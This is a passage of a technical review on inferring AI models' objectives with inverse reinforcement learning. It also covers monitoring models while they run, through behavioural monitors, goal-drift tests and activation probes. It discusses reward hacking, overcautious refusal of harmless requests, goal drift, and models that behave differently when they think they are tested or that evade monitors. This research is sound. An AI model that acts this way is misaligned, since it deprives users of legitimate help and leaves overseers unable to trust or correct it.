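The choice of demonstrations depends on whose objective the observer wants to infer. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token of text written by people, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats as imitation. The human texts are the demonstrations, so any reward inferred from them describes the writers. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use IRL with human text as demonstrations to improve fine-tuning. An observer who wants to know what a trained model is optimising needs the model's own outputs.

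Most such studies look at models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the experiments below, an automatic classifier or an existing reward model usually stands in for people. A typical demonstration is a pair of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. The observer assumes the trained model's response has the higher reward.

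### Inferring a reward from outputs

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, to write less toxic text and then tried to recover the reward. The models have 70 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The inferred reward was a weighted sum of numbers that the original model computes when it reads a text. They chose the weights with a max-margin method descended from Abbeel and Ng's, and penalised errors more heavily when they favoured toxic text.

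The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, although the abstract gives "up to 85%". According to an appendix, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99% of non-toxic test sentences but only half of the toxic ones, which would be about 75% accuracy on a balanced test.

These figures are weak evidence of what the models were optimising. The sentences came from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and stood in for perfect demonstrations. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would learn the same distinction without any RLHF-trained model. The result depended more on the models when RLHF had gone badly and hardly changed how toxic the text was. In that case, accuracy for the 70M model fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

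A simpler test did use the model's outputs. The 70M model completed sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]", and after RLHF none of its 500 completions was toxic. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. The labels still shaped the demonstrations, because the researchers took only non-toxic outputs from the trained model and only toxic ones from the original.

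Joselowitz and colleagues also trained the original models on the inferred rewards. This lowered the 70M model's probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, while training on the true reward lowered it to 6.7%. The 410M model is a poor test because even the true reward lowered the probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

Joselowitz and colleagues fitted 60 reward functions and compared eight that classified the sentences about equally well. Some mostly gave high scores to non-toxic text, and others mostly gave low scores to toxic text. The researchers see these as different human preferences that a developer could choose between. But when each response gets a single reward, subtracting a constant turns the first kind of function into the second without changing any choice between responses, so some of the differences between the functions may be meaningless.

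### Learning from the pairs the reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, argue that standard methods give too much weight to easy pairs, such as a polite reply and a stream of abuse, where almost any plausible reward favours the polite reply. Their method, *failure-aware IRL*, looks for "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. For these pairs, it adds a second, corrective reward and requires a clearer preference. The emphasis on failures fades during training so that noise in the data doesn't dominate the result.

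They tested it on four models with 135 to 410 million parameters, with 20,000 pairs of responses for each model family. A toxicity classifier provided the training reward. These are the results for Pythia-410M with the maximum entropy version:

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
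| Failure-aware, failures found from close scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, and higher is better for both. The STARC distance runs from 0 to 2 here, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart.

The reward that predicted the labels best was also the furthest from the true reward. With the max-margin version, the distance also rose as F1 improved, from 0.686 to 0.850. According to the paper's text, the method that needs no labels had the lowest distance, but the paper's table shows the opposite. Only the versions that used true toxicity labels to find failures came closer to the true reward, and an auditor who doesn't know the objective wouldn't have those labels.

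Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the feasible set, as any extra constraint would, but a smaller set is better only if it still contains the true reward. Two responses may have close scores because the true reward barely distinguishes them, and requiring a clear preference between them then moves the estimate away from the true reward. That would explain the results in the table.

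The inferred reward was still useful for training. SmolLM2-360M produced about 6% toxic outputs when trained on it, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. A reward can evidently reproduce the main effect of training while scoring many individual texts differently from the true reward.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL. The reward for a response o is θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a frozen language model computes from the text and θ is a list of unknown weights. If o⁺ comes from the trained model and o⁻ from the original, the likelihood of the pair is

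P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

The formula is the same as in the junction example, with two responses instead of two roads. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (Pythia-70M) to 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B) and wrote continuations of about 20 tokens.

The audit has three stages. In the first two, Bou and colleagues infer the distribution and check how far to trust it. They divide the pairs into five rounds, use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, and track the log determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the distribution narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 with a single round and −897 with five, while accuracy on pairs was about the same, at 76% and 75%. They interpret the fall as a large reduction in the ambiguity of the reward.

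The change looks larger than it is because the measure adds up small changes over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's hidden state, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from the approximation used.

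That approximation is a more serious concern. Bou and colleagues represent the posterior as a normal distribution in which all the weights are independent. In the earlier example of the coin and the wall, behaviour revealed c + w but not c − w, so the standard deviation of c − w should stay at 1.41 however many visits are observed. The approximation would lower it to about 0.3 after 100 visits and 0.003 after a million, because it can represent a precise sum only by narrowing the distributions of both weights. The audit's measure would then show the ambiguity disappearing when it hadn't changed. Features computed by language models are often correlated, so the same could happen in a real audit.

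The second stage also flags unfamiliar responses, where the inferred reward may not apply. The variance of the reward correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.989) with a response's distance from the training data. Most of this follows from the formula. With independent weights, the variance is

Σⱼ σⱼ² φⱼ(o)²

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of weight j. Bou and colleagues rescale every feature to have a mean of zero, so a response far from the average has large values of φⱼ² and therefore a large variance. The correlation would be about as high if the inferred reward were completely wrong. As with a Gaussian process, a high variance is a good warning about unfamiliar inputs, but a low one doesn't guarantee a correct reward.

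In another test, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The variance distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, but it wasn't designed to detect odd keywords. Simple distance from the training data would have been a fairer comparison and might have done about as well as the variance.

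In the optional third stage, which is the most demanding, Bou and colleagues train the original model on the average inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true one. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. With rewards from later rounds, the text was coherent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

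Retraining exposes errors that a test on recorded pairs can miss, because it pushes the new model towards text that the inferred reward scores highly. The pairs contained few meaningless fragments, so a reward that scored such fragments too highly lost little accuracy. Passing the retraining test shows that the inferred reward can replace the true one for that starting model and amount of optimisation. Stronger optimisation could still expose other errors.

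### Finding the features behind reward hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a trained model with its original, but they aim to find which parts of the inferred reward encourage hacking. They assume that RLHF reached its exact optimum. If R is the reward, λ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, and Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1, the trained model is

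π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

This is the formula from the earlier example in which a robot learned to take a shortcut. An observer can't compute Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible response. Beigi and colleagues avoid computing it by training a separate reward network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of five responses to the same prompt, where the other four come from the original model. Z(x) is the same for all five, so it cancels, and the network learns R/λ up to a constant for each prompt.

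The method was tested on five existing reward models, mostly with Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as "at least 0.89". The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. Their top-scoring tenths of responses, where reward hacking is most likely, overlapped by about 90%. In one comparison, training on the inferred reward achieved about 94% of the improvement from the original RLHF.

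To break the reward into parts, they use the fact that the last step of the reward network is a weighted sum. If h is the list of numbers just before this step, the reward is w · h plus a constant. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites h as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. If feature i has activity fᵢ and points in the direction dᵢ, the reward is approximately

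R ≈ Σᵢ (w · dᵢ) fᵢ + constant

so each feature adds a definite amount to the score of each response. The sparse autoencoder's training penalises errors in the reward as well as errors in h, which keeps the parts that matter for the score.

The observer then needs 100 to 500 examples of responses known to be hacked. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues calculate

(average contribution in hacked responses − average in all responses) / standard deviation in all responses

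and flag the feature if this is above 2 and its contribution to hacked responses is positive. Suppose a feature for repeating the question normally adds 0.1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and adds 0.7 in hacked responses. Its index is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for relevant facts might add much more, say 2.0 normally and 2.2 in hacked responses, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 its index is only 0.4.

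In a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which Beigi and colleagues grouped into wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model, it flagged 19 features related to refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. The combined contribution of the flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward score.

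The researchers then trained the models on a reward that subtracts the flagged features' contribution. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than the features' labels, because changing the reward changed the behaviour as predicted. But the features belong to the researchers' reward network and may not exist inside the language model. The method also needs known examples, so it is better at explaining a recognised kind of hacking than at discovering a new one.

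A reward inferred by comparing a language model before and after RLHF describes only how the two versions differ. If both give polite answers 90% of the time, the inferred reward for politeness is zero, however firmly the trained model would stay polite under pressure. An objective that the model learned in pretraining and that RLHF left unchanged would be missing from the inferred reward.

### Reading a reward from the model's probabilities

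Someone with access to a model's probabilities can write down a reward without fitting anything. Taking logarithms of the RLHF formula gives

R(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) uses this to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. It substitutes the formula into the probability that people prefer one response to another. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and training can adjust π directly. The formula's first term, λ log(π/π₀), is the *implicit reward*.

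We can interpret the implicit reward as the model's objective only if we assume that the trained model is exactly optimal for some reward, given the original model and λ. Such a reward exists for any two models that give every response some probability, so, as with the bottle cap, finding one is not evidence for the assumption.

The implicit reward alone also doesn't predict what a model will do. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked new pairs of answers correctly 99.3% of the time, yet the model never produced a correct route. Training had made correct answers more likely than in the original model, but they were still extremely unlikely.

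Razin and colleagues also compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text. They trained both on the same preferences, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards tended to be less accurate when the test responses had been paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. They argue that this is because an implicit reward depends heavily on the exact tokens, so raising the reward for one answer may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. This makes an implicit reward a poor candidate for a model's objective, since it can change when only the wording does.

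Li and colleagues derive a different reward, which needs only one model. Just before it picks a token, a language model gives each option a number called a *logit*, and the probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its logit. A maximum causal entropy agent's policy has the same form, so Li and colleagues treat the logits as soft Q-values, with β set to match the scale, and compute the soft value V of each state from them. Since adding a token has only one result and there is no discounting, the reward is the Q-value of a token minus the value of the text it leads to:

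r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

They call this the *endogenous reward*. Over a complete response, the values cancel in the same way as in potential shaping, leaving

total reward = (1/β) log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

Because the second term is the same for every response to the prompt, the endogenous reward ranks responses by their probability under the model and is again only the policy in another form.

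The derivation assumes that the writers of the training text were maximum causal entropy agents with the same reward, and that the model has learned their probabilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the first assumption as a requirement that the training data be near-optimal expert demonstrations. That may be reasonable for a carefully chosen set of answers, but it is hardly reasonable for internet text, where the inferred reward would be higher for a common mistake than for a rare correct answer.

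Li and colleagues say that the true reward cannot be recovered, even with perfect knowledge of the writers' policy. They instead prove a bound on the error in predicted preferences between two responses. With β = 1, this error is at most half the number of tokens times the largest error in any token's log probability. For responses of 200 tokens, a largest error of 0.01 makes the bound 1, which is the maximum possible error in a predicted preference.

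*LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and concludes from the same argument that the logits are inherently soft Q-values, so the reward can be computed directly from them. But adding 5 to every logit at one point in a text raises the endogenous reward of each possible token at that point by 5 and lowers that of the token before it by 5, while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. The logits are therefore only one of the sets of Q-values that fit the text, and the training objective did not favour it over the others.

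In Li and colleagues' experiments, the endogenous reward did better than asking a language model to judge the responses, and could surpass reward models trained on human preferences. It is therefore a useful measure of quality, perhaps because good answers often resemble common ones. But optimising it makes a language model drift towards the most predictable text, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls "triviality bias". Similarly, at the junction, the best policy under a reward of log π is always to turn left unless there is a bonus for randomising. The paper's remedy is to compare a specialist model with a general one and add a correction that depends on the probabilities.

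The implicit and endogenous rewards can rank the same model's answers differently. Suppose that training raises the probability of answer A from 1% to 2% and that of answer B from 50% to 55%. With λ = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.07 for A and 0.01 for B. The endogenous reward is higher for B, which is far more probable. The implicit reward is based on the assumption that a model without a reward would behave like the original model, and the endogenous reward on the assumption that it would choose tokens at random. The trained model's outputs cannot show which assumption is right, because both rewards fit its probabilities exactly.

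### Whether a match with known labels is enough

The experiments that inferred or tested a reward used small models and narrow tasks:

| Study | Model sizes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70M and 410M | toxicity |
| Patel and colleagues | 135M to 410M | toxicity |
| Bou and colleagues | 70M to 8B | toxicity, helpfulness |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7B and 8B | five reward models, excessive length, overcaution |
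| Razin and colleagues | 1B to 8B | ranking responses, a route puzzle |

Larger models seem to give better results on toxicity. Bou and colleagues' F1 for single texts rose from 0.75 with the 1B version of Llama to 0.85 with the 8B version. On helpfulness, which is harder to define, accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.9%. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger, and Patel and colleagues list models above 70 billion parameters as future work.

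The tasks differ even more than the sizes. Many models now work as agents that run programs, search for information and react to what they find. They don't control a tool's output or a user's reply, so the same action can have different outcomes, and redistribution over next states again makes the reward ambiguous. A reward for 20-token continuations also can't show whether a model will accept a worse result now to get a better one fifty steps later.

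A larger model wouldn't solve the problem with the labels. Suppose that every toxic text in a test contains a swear word and no other text does. A reward for avoiding swear words and a reward for avoiding cruelty then match the labels equally well, like the coin and the wall. But the two rewards would score a cruel message in polite language differently, or a friendly one full of swearing. Patel and colleagues' results show that the problem occurs in practice, since better agreement with the labels went together with a greater distance from the true reward.

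Even agreement with the "true" reward is hard to interpret. In these experiments, that reward is the one used to train the model, so it corresponds to the fitness function. The model may have learned a proxy for it, as the CoinRun agent did. A perfect method would then recover the proxy and appear to fail when compared with the training reward. A method that only found the most obvious difference between toxic and polite text might score better while missing what the model had learned.

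A more informative experiment would start with two models that behave alike on the training prompts but have learned different rules, such as one that avoids swear words and one that avoids cruelty. The researchers would confirm the difference on polite insults and friendly swearing, then hide those examples from the auditor. An auditor who saw only the training prompts should report that both rules remain possible. Given a few of the hidden examples, the auditor should infer different rewards for the two models and predict how each would respond to the rest.

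## Monitoring an inferred objective while a system runs

An audit describes a system's objective at one moment. The objective may change later, through further training or through what an agent reads during a long task. A developer can therefore treat the inferred objective as a *monitored quantity*, a number they estimate repeatedly while the system runs and respond to when it crosses a threshold.

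### The parts of a monitor

The monitor infers a reward from a *window* of recent behaviour and calculates how uncertain that estimate is. It then measures the *distance* between the estimate and a *reference objective*, which may be a reward inferred earlier or one the designers wrote. If the distance exceeds a *threshold*, the monitor triggers a *response*, such as alerting a person or switching to a simpler controller.

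At the junction from the earlier sections, suppose the observer knows that the agent used to value A at 1 more than B, with β = 1. In the latest 100 visits, the agent went left to A only 55 times. The new estimate of the difference in value is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, with a standard error of √(1/55 + 1/45), also 0.20. This is 0.80 below the old value, or about four standard errors. If nothing had changed, the agent would go left 55 or fewer times in only about one in 10,000 sets of 100 visits.

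A threshold of two standard errors would catch smaller changes, but it would also raise a false alarm in about one window in 20, which is more than once a day for a monitor that checks every hour. A longer window makes the estimate more precise. A fall from 1 to 0.8 amounts to four standard errors only after about 1,900 visits. But the agent may change during a long window. If it went left on 73% of the first 50 visits and 37% of the last 50, the overall figure would still be 55%, and the estimate of 0.20 would not show that the agent now prefers B. Inferring a reward that varies over time, as in the study of thirsty mice, avoids this averaging but requires an assumption about how fast goals can change.

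The choice of reference also matters, because a monitor that compares each window only with the previous one will miss a preference that shrinks by 0.1 per window, even though the preference will be gone after ten windows. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes a fixed baseline taken from an agent's first 20 interactions. An index combines 12 measures of behaviour, such as which tools the agent uses, over the latest 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The index tracks how stable the behaviour is but doesn't infer an objective, and Rath tested it only in simulation. Twenty interactions also make a weak baseline. At the junction, a reference estimated from 20 visits would have a standard error of about 0.5, so the fall of 0.80 would be only about one and a half standard errors.

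Some distances can't detect this change. STARC ignores the scale of a reward, so the distance between a reward difference of 1 and one of 0.2 is 0. The distance would rise only once the agent preferred B.

### Three explanations for one alarm

The alarm at the junction doesn't mean that the agent has a new goal. The estimate of 0.20 assumes that β is still 1 and that left still leads to A. Each of the following changes would produce the same behaviour:

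| What changed | Log odds of going left | Left turns that end at C | Choice of D at a second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is now worth only 0.2 more than B | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | none | 88% |
| β has fallen to 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | none | 60% |
| Left now leads half the time to C, worth −0.6 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2 | half | 88% |

The last two columns show the extra observations that would tell the explanations apart. If the road has changed, about 27 of the 55 left turns should have ended at C, which the observer can check. To test β, the observer needs another choice that doesn't involve A or B. Suppose the agent used to value D at 2 more than E, and so chose D 88% of the time. A lower β would reduce that to 60%, while a change in the value of A alone would leave it at 88%.

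No choice can distinguish a lower β from all the agent's rewards shrinking together, since behaviour reveals only the product of the two.

The right response depends on the explanation. A new goal may be a reason to stop the agent, and a lower β may point to a fault that makes its choices erratic. If the road has changed, the agent is responding sensibly and the observer should correct the model of the dynamics.

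### A controller with a supervising layer

Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues (2021), in *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy*, built a complete loop from monitoring to response, with a different quantity. Their controller has two layers. The lower layer uses reinforcement learning to follow a target with little effort. It minimises the discounted total of

(x − r)ᵀQ(x − r) + uᵀRu

where x is the state of the vehicle, r is the target and u is the steering. The weights Q and R set the cost of each kind of error and of steering. This layer ignores safety. A "metacognitive" layer above it monitors safety and can change the weights and the target. Mustafa and colleagues argue that no fixed reward suits every circumstance. On a slippery road, for instance, a car that still aims for its usual speed must either miss its target or break a safety rule.

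The designers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay within 1 metre of the target line". Each rule has a margin, which is positive as long as the rule holds. If m is the smallest margin, the fitness function is the discounted future total of

2 log(1 + 1/m)

and is infinite if the vehicle is going to break a rule. Lower values are better. A car on the target line has a margin of 1 metre and adds about 1.4 to the total per second, while a car 0.9 metres away adds about 4.8. Another rule requires the vehicle to get close to its target within a set time, so it can't stay safe by going nowhere.

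The paper replaces the smallest margin with a smoother quantity, but the printed formula adds the margins. A margin of 5 on one rule could then hide a margin of −1 on another.

The supervising layer works in four steps:

1. A GP learns the fitness function from recorded driving. Its inputs are the vehicle's state and the reward's weights and target, so it can also predict fitness for rewards that the system hasn't tried.
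2. The monitor compares the predicted change in fitness between two moments with what the vehicle accumulated in between. If the average discrepancy over a window exceeds a threshold, something has changed.
3. The monitor then compares the current fitness function with a library of safe ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It intervenes only if none of them is close enough, because many changes are harmless.
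4. To intervene, it looks for a safe reward as close as possible to the old one. A second GP predicts how well each candidate would do, and the search tests only candidates that it is confident will score above a safety threshold.

In the simulation, a 1,300-kilogram car travelling at 16 metres per second changed lanes after four seconds. With all four weights in Q set to 10 and R set to 2, it changed lanes successfully. When the researchers altered the car's dynamics at four seconds, the car wavered and left its lane with the same weights, and the fitness value rose. The supervising layer then raised the weight on sideways position to 96, cut the other three to between 1 and 1.5, and halved R. With these weights, the car stayed in its lane under the altered dynamics, and the predicted fitness value fell towards zero.

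This is one simulation with one kind of change. Mustafa and colleagues report no violations after the adjustment, but the target line jumps by 2 metres when the lane change begins, so the car must briefly break the 1-metre rule as written. They also don't report whether the new weights would have worked from the start. If so, the car might not have needed a supervisor.

Designers specify this fitness function rather than inferring it from behaviour. That avoids the ambiguities of IRL, but the monitor can detect only dangers that someone has written into a rule. The two kinds of monitor can also conflict. After the intervention, an observer applying IRL to the car would correctly find that its objective had changed, so an objective monitor would need a new reference each time the supervisor adjusted the reward.

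### Goal drift in language-model agents

Studies of *goal drift* test whether a language-model agent keeps pursuing the goal it was given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, sets a goal such as maximising profit, while other messages push the agent towards a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. The report scores drift through action, such as buying the wrong stocks, separately from drift through inaction, such as failing to sell them after the goal has changed.

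Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same market with a score based on what the agent holds at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in aligned stocks − money in misaligned stocks) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in aligned stocks and 20% in misaligned ones scores 0.2.

Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed close to zero drift. The researchers then gave the other models a record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In a harder test, the record contained 32 steps of cutting emissions, after which the goal was meant to switch to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. All these models are older than the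 leading ones of late 2026, which may drift less or in other ways.

An observer can't tell from the score what a drifting agent wants. In the harder test, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. They may have valued low emissions, been reluctant to sell anything, or thought that the instructions covered only new money. Misunderstanding explains at least some drift, because in the simpler test GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. An observer could separate the other two explanations by giving the agent old holdings that are neither profitable nor low in emissions and seeing whether it keeps them.

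A high drift score isn't necessarily bad either. Menon and colleagues also told agents to put insured patients first in an emergency room, while messages and patient deaths pushed them towards treating the sickest first. The score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order under that instruction, so an agent that ignored insurance to save lives would get a high drift score.

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) build an "intent profile" from an organisation's policies, the agent's role and its configuration. The profile lists what the agent is for, which tools and data it may use and what it must not do. A detector then checks the agent's actions against the profile. On more than 10,000 recorded runs, it separated bad runs from good ones with an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.897 when given the agent's raw configuration instead and 0.843 when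 given no context.

Like the studies of goal drift, this method scores departures from a stated objective rather than inferring one. That suits a company that wants to enforce its own rules, but the method doesn't show what an agent that breaks them is pursuing.

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and a detector flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones. In 100,000 runs it will flag 90 bad ones and 4,995 good ones, so about 98% of its alarms will be false.

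### Training against the monitor

If a developer uses a monitor's alarms as a training signal, training rewards anything that prevents an alarm. An agent can prevent alarms by having the right goal, but also by merely looking normal on whatever the monitor measures. If the monitor covers only the original junction, an agent can learn to go left there 73% of the time and pursue something else everywhere else. The estimate will stay at 1, and more visits will only shrink its standard error.

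Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the wrong goal, and the monitor flags 90 of those and no others. A developer who discards the flagged models keeps 910, of which 10, or 1.1%, have the wrong goal. Another developer retrains the flagged models until the alarms stop. If half of them learn the right goal and half learn only to avoid the alarm, 55 of the 1,000 models still have the wrong goal, and the monitor flags none of them.

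A model may learn to evade a monitor even without feedback from it. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a round-up on the forum LessWrong, summarises research in which training on texts about monitors or evaluation design caused models to evade monitors and to score as safer on benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats avoiding incentives for obfuscation and evasion as a separate topic.

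An agent that can tell when someone is watching creates a similar problem. If all the data come from observed behaviour, "being watched" never varies, like the wall that always stood beside the coin, so the observer can't learn from the data how the agent acts when it thinks it is alone. To test this at the junction, the observer could put up a camera on a random half of visits. If the agent goes left on 73 of 100 visits with the camera and 55 of 100 without it, the difference in log odds is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.30. That would be fairly strong evidence that the camera matters, but only if the agent believes that nobody is watching when the camera is gone.

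Language models can believe they are being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases of this from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Such a belief makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have acted differently. One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. According to the LessWrong round-up, replaying real conversations and simulating deployments measures misbehaviour more accurately.

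### Monitors that read internal activity

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found those beliefs by translating the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, into words. They train two copies of the model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The description must carry information for the reconstruction to be good, but training doesn't directly require it to be true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

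Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software, describes a narrower tool in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it in real time. Such a probe can recognise a known kind of misbehaviour but doesn't recover a reward function.

Internal monitors are faster, since a probe can react to a single action, while the junction monitor needed 100 visits. They can also pick up reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is becoming more urgent at Anthropic because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

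OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first of several layers, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The later layers help reduce false alarms. In the example of 100,000 runs, if a reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain for the next layer. This assumes that the reviewer and the probe don't tend to misjudge the same runs.

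Reading activations requires access to the network, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. It also requires knowing what the activations mean, and that may change when the model is retrained. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Training a model against an internal monitor, such as a probe, may be even riskier than training it against a behavioural one. The model can satisfy a probe without behaving any better, by representing the same plan in a form the probe doesn't recognise, whereas to satisfy a behavioural monitor it must at least behave well in the situations the monitor covers.
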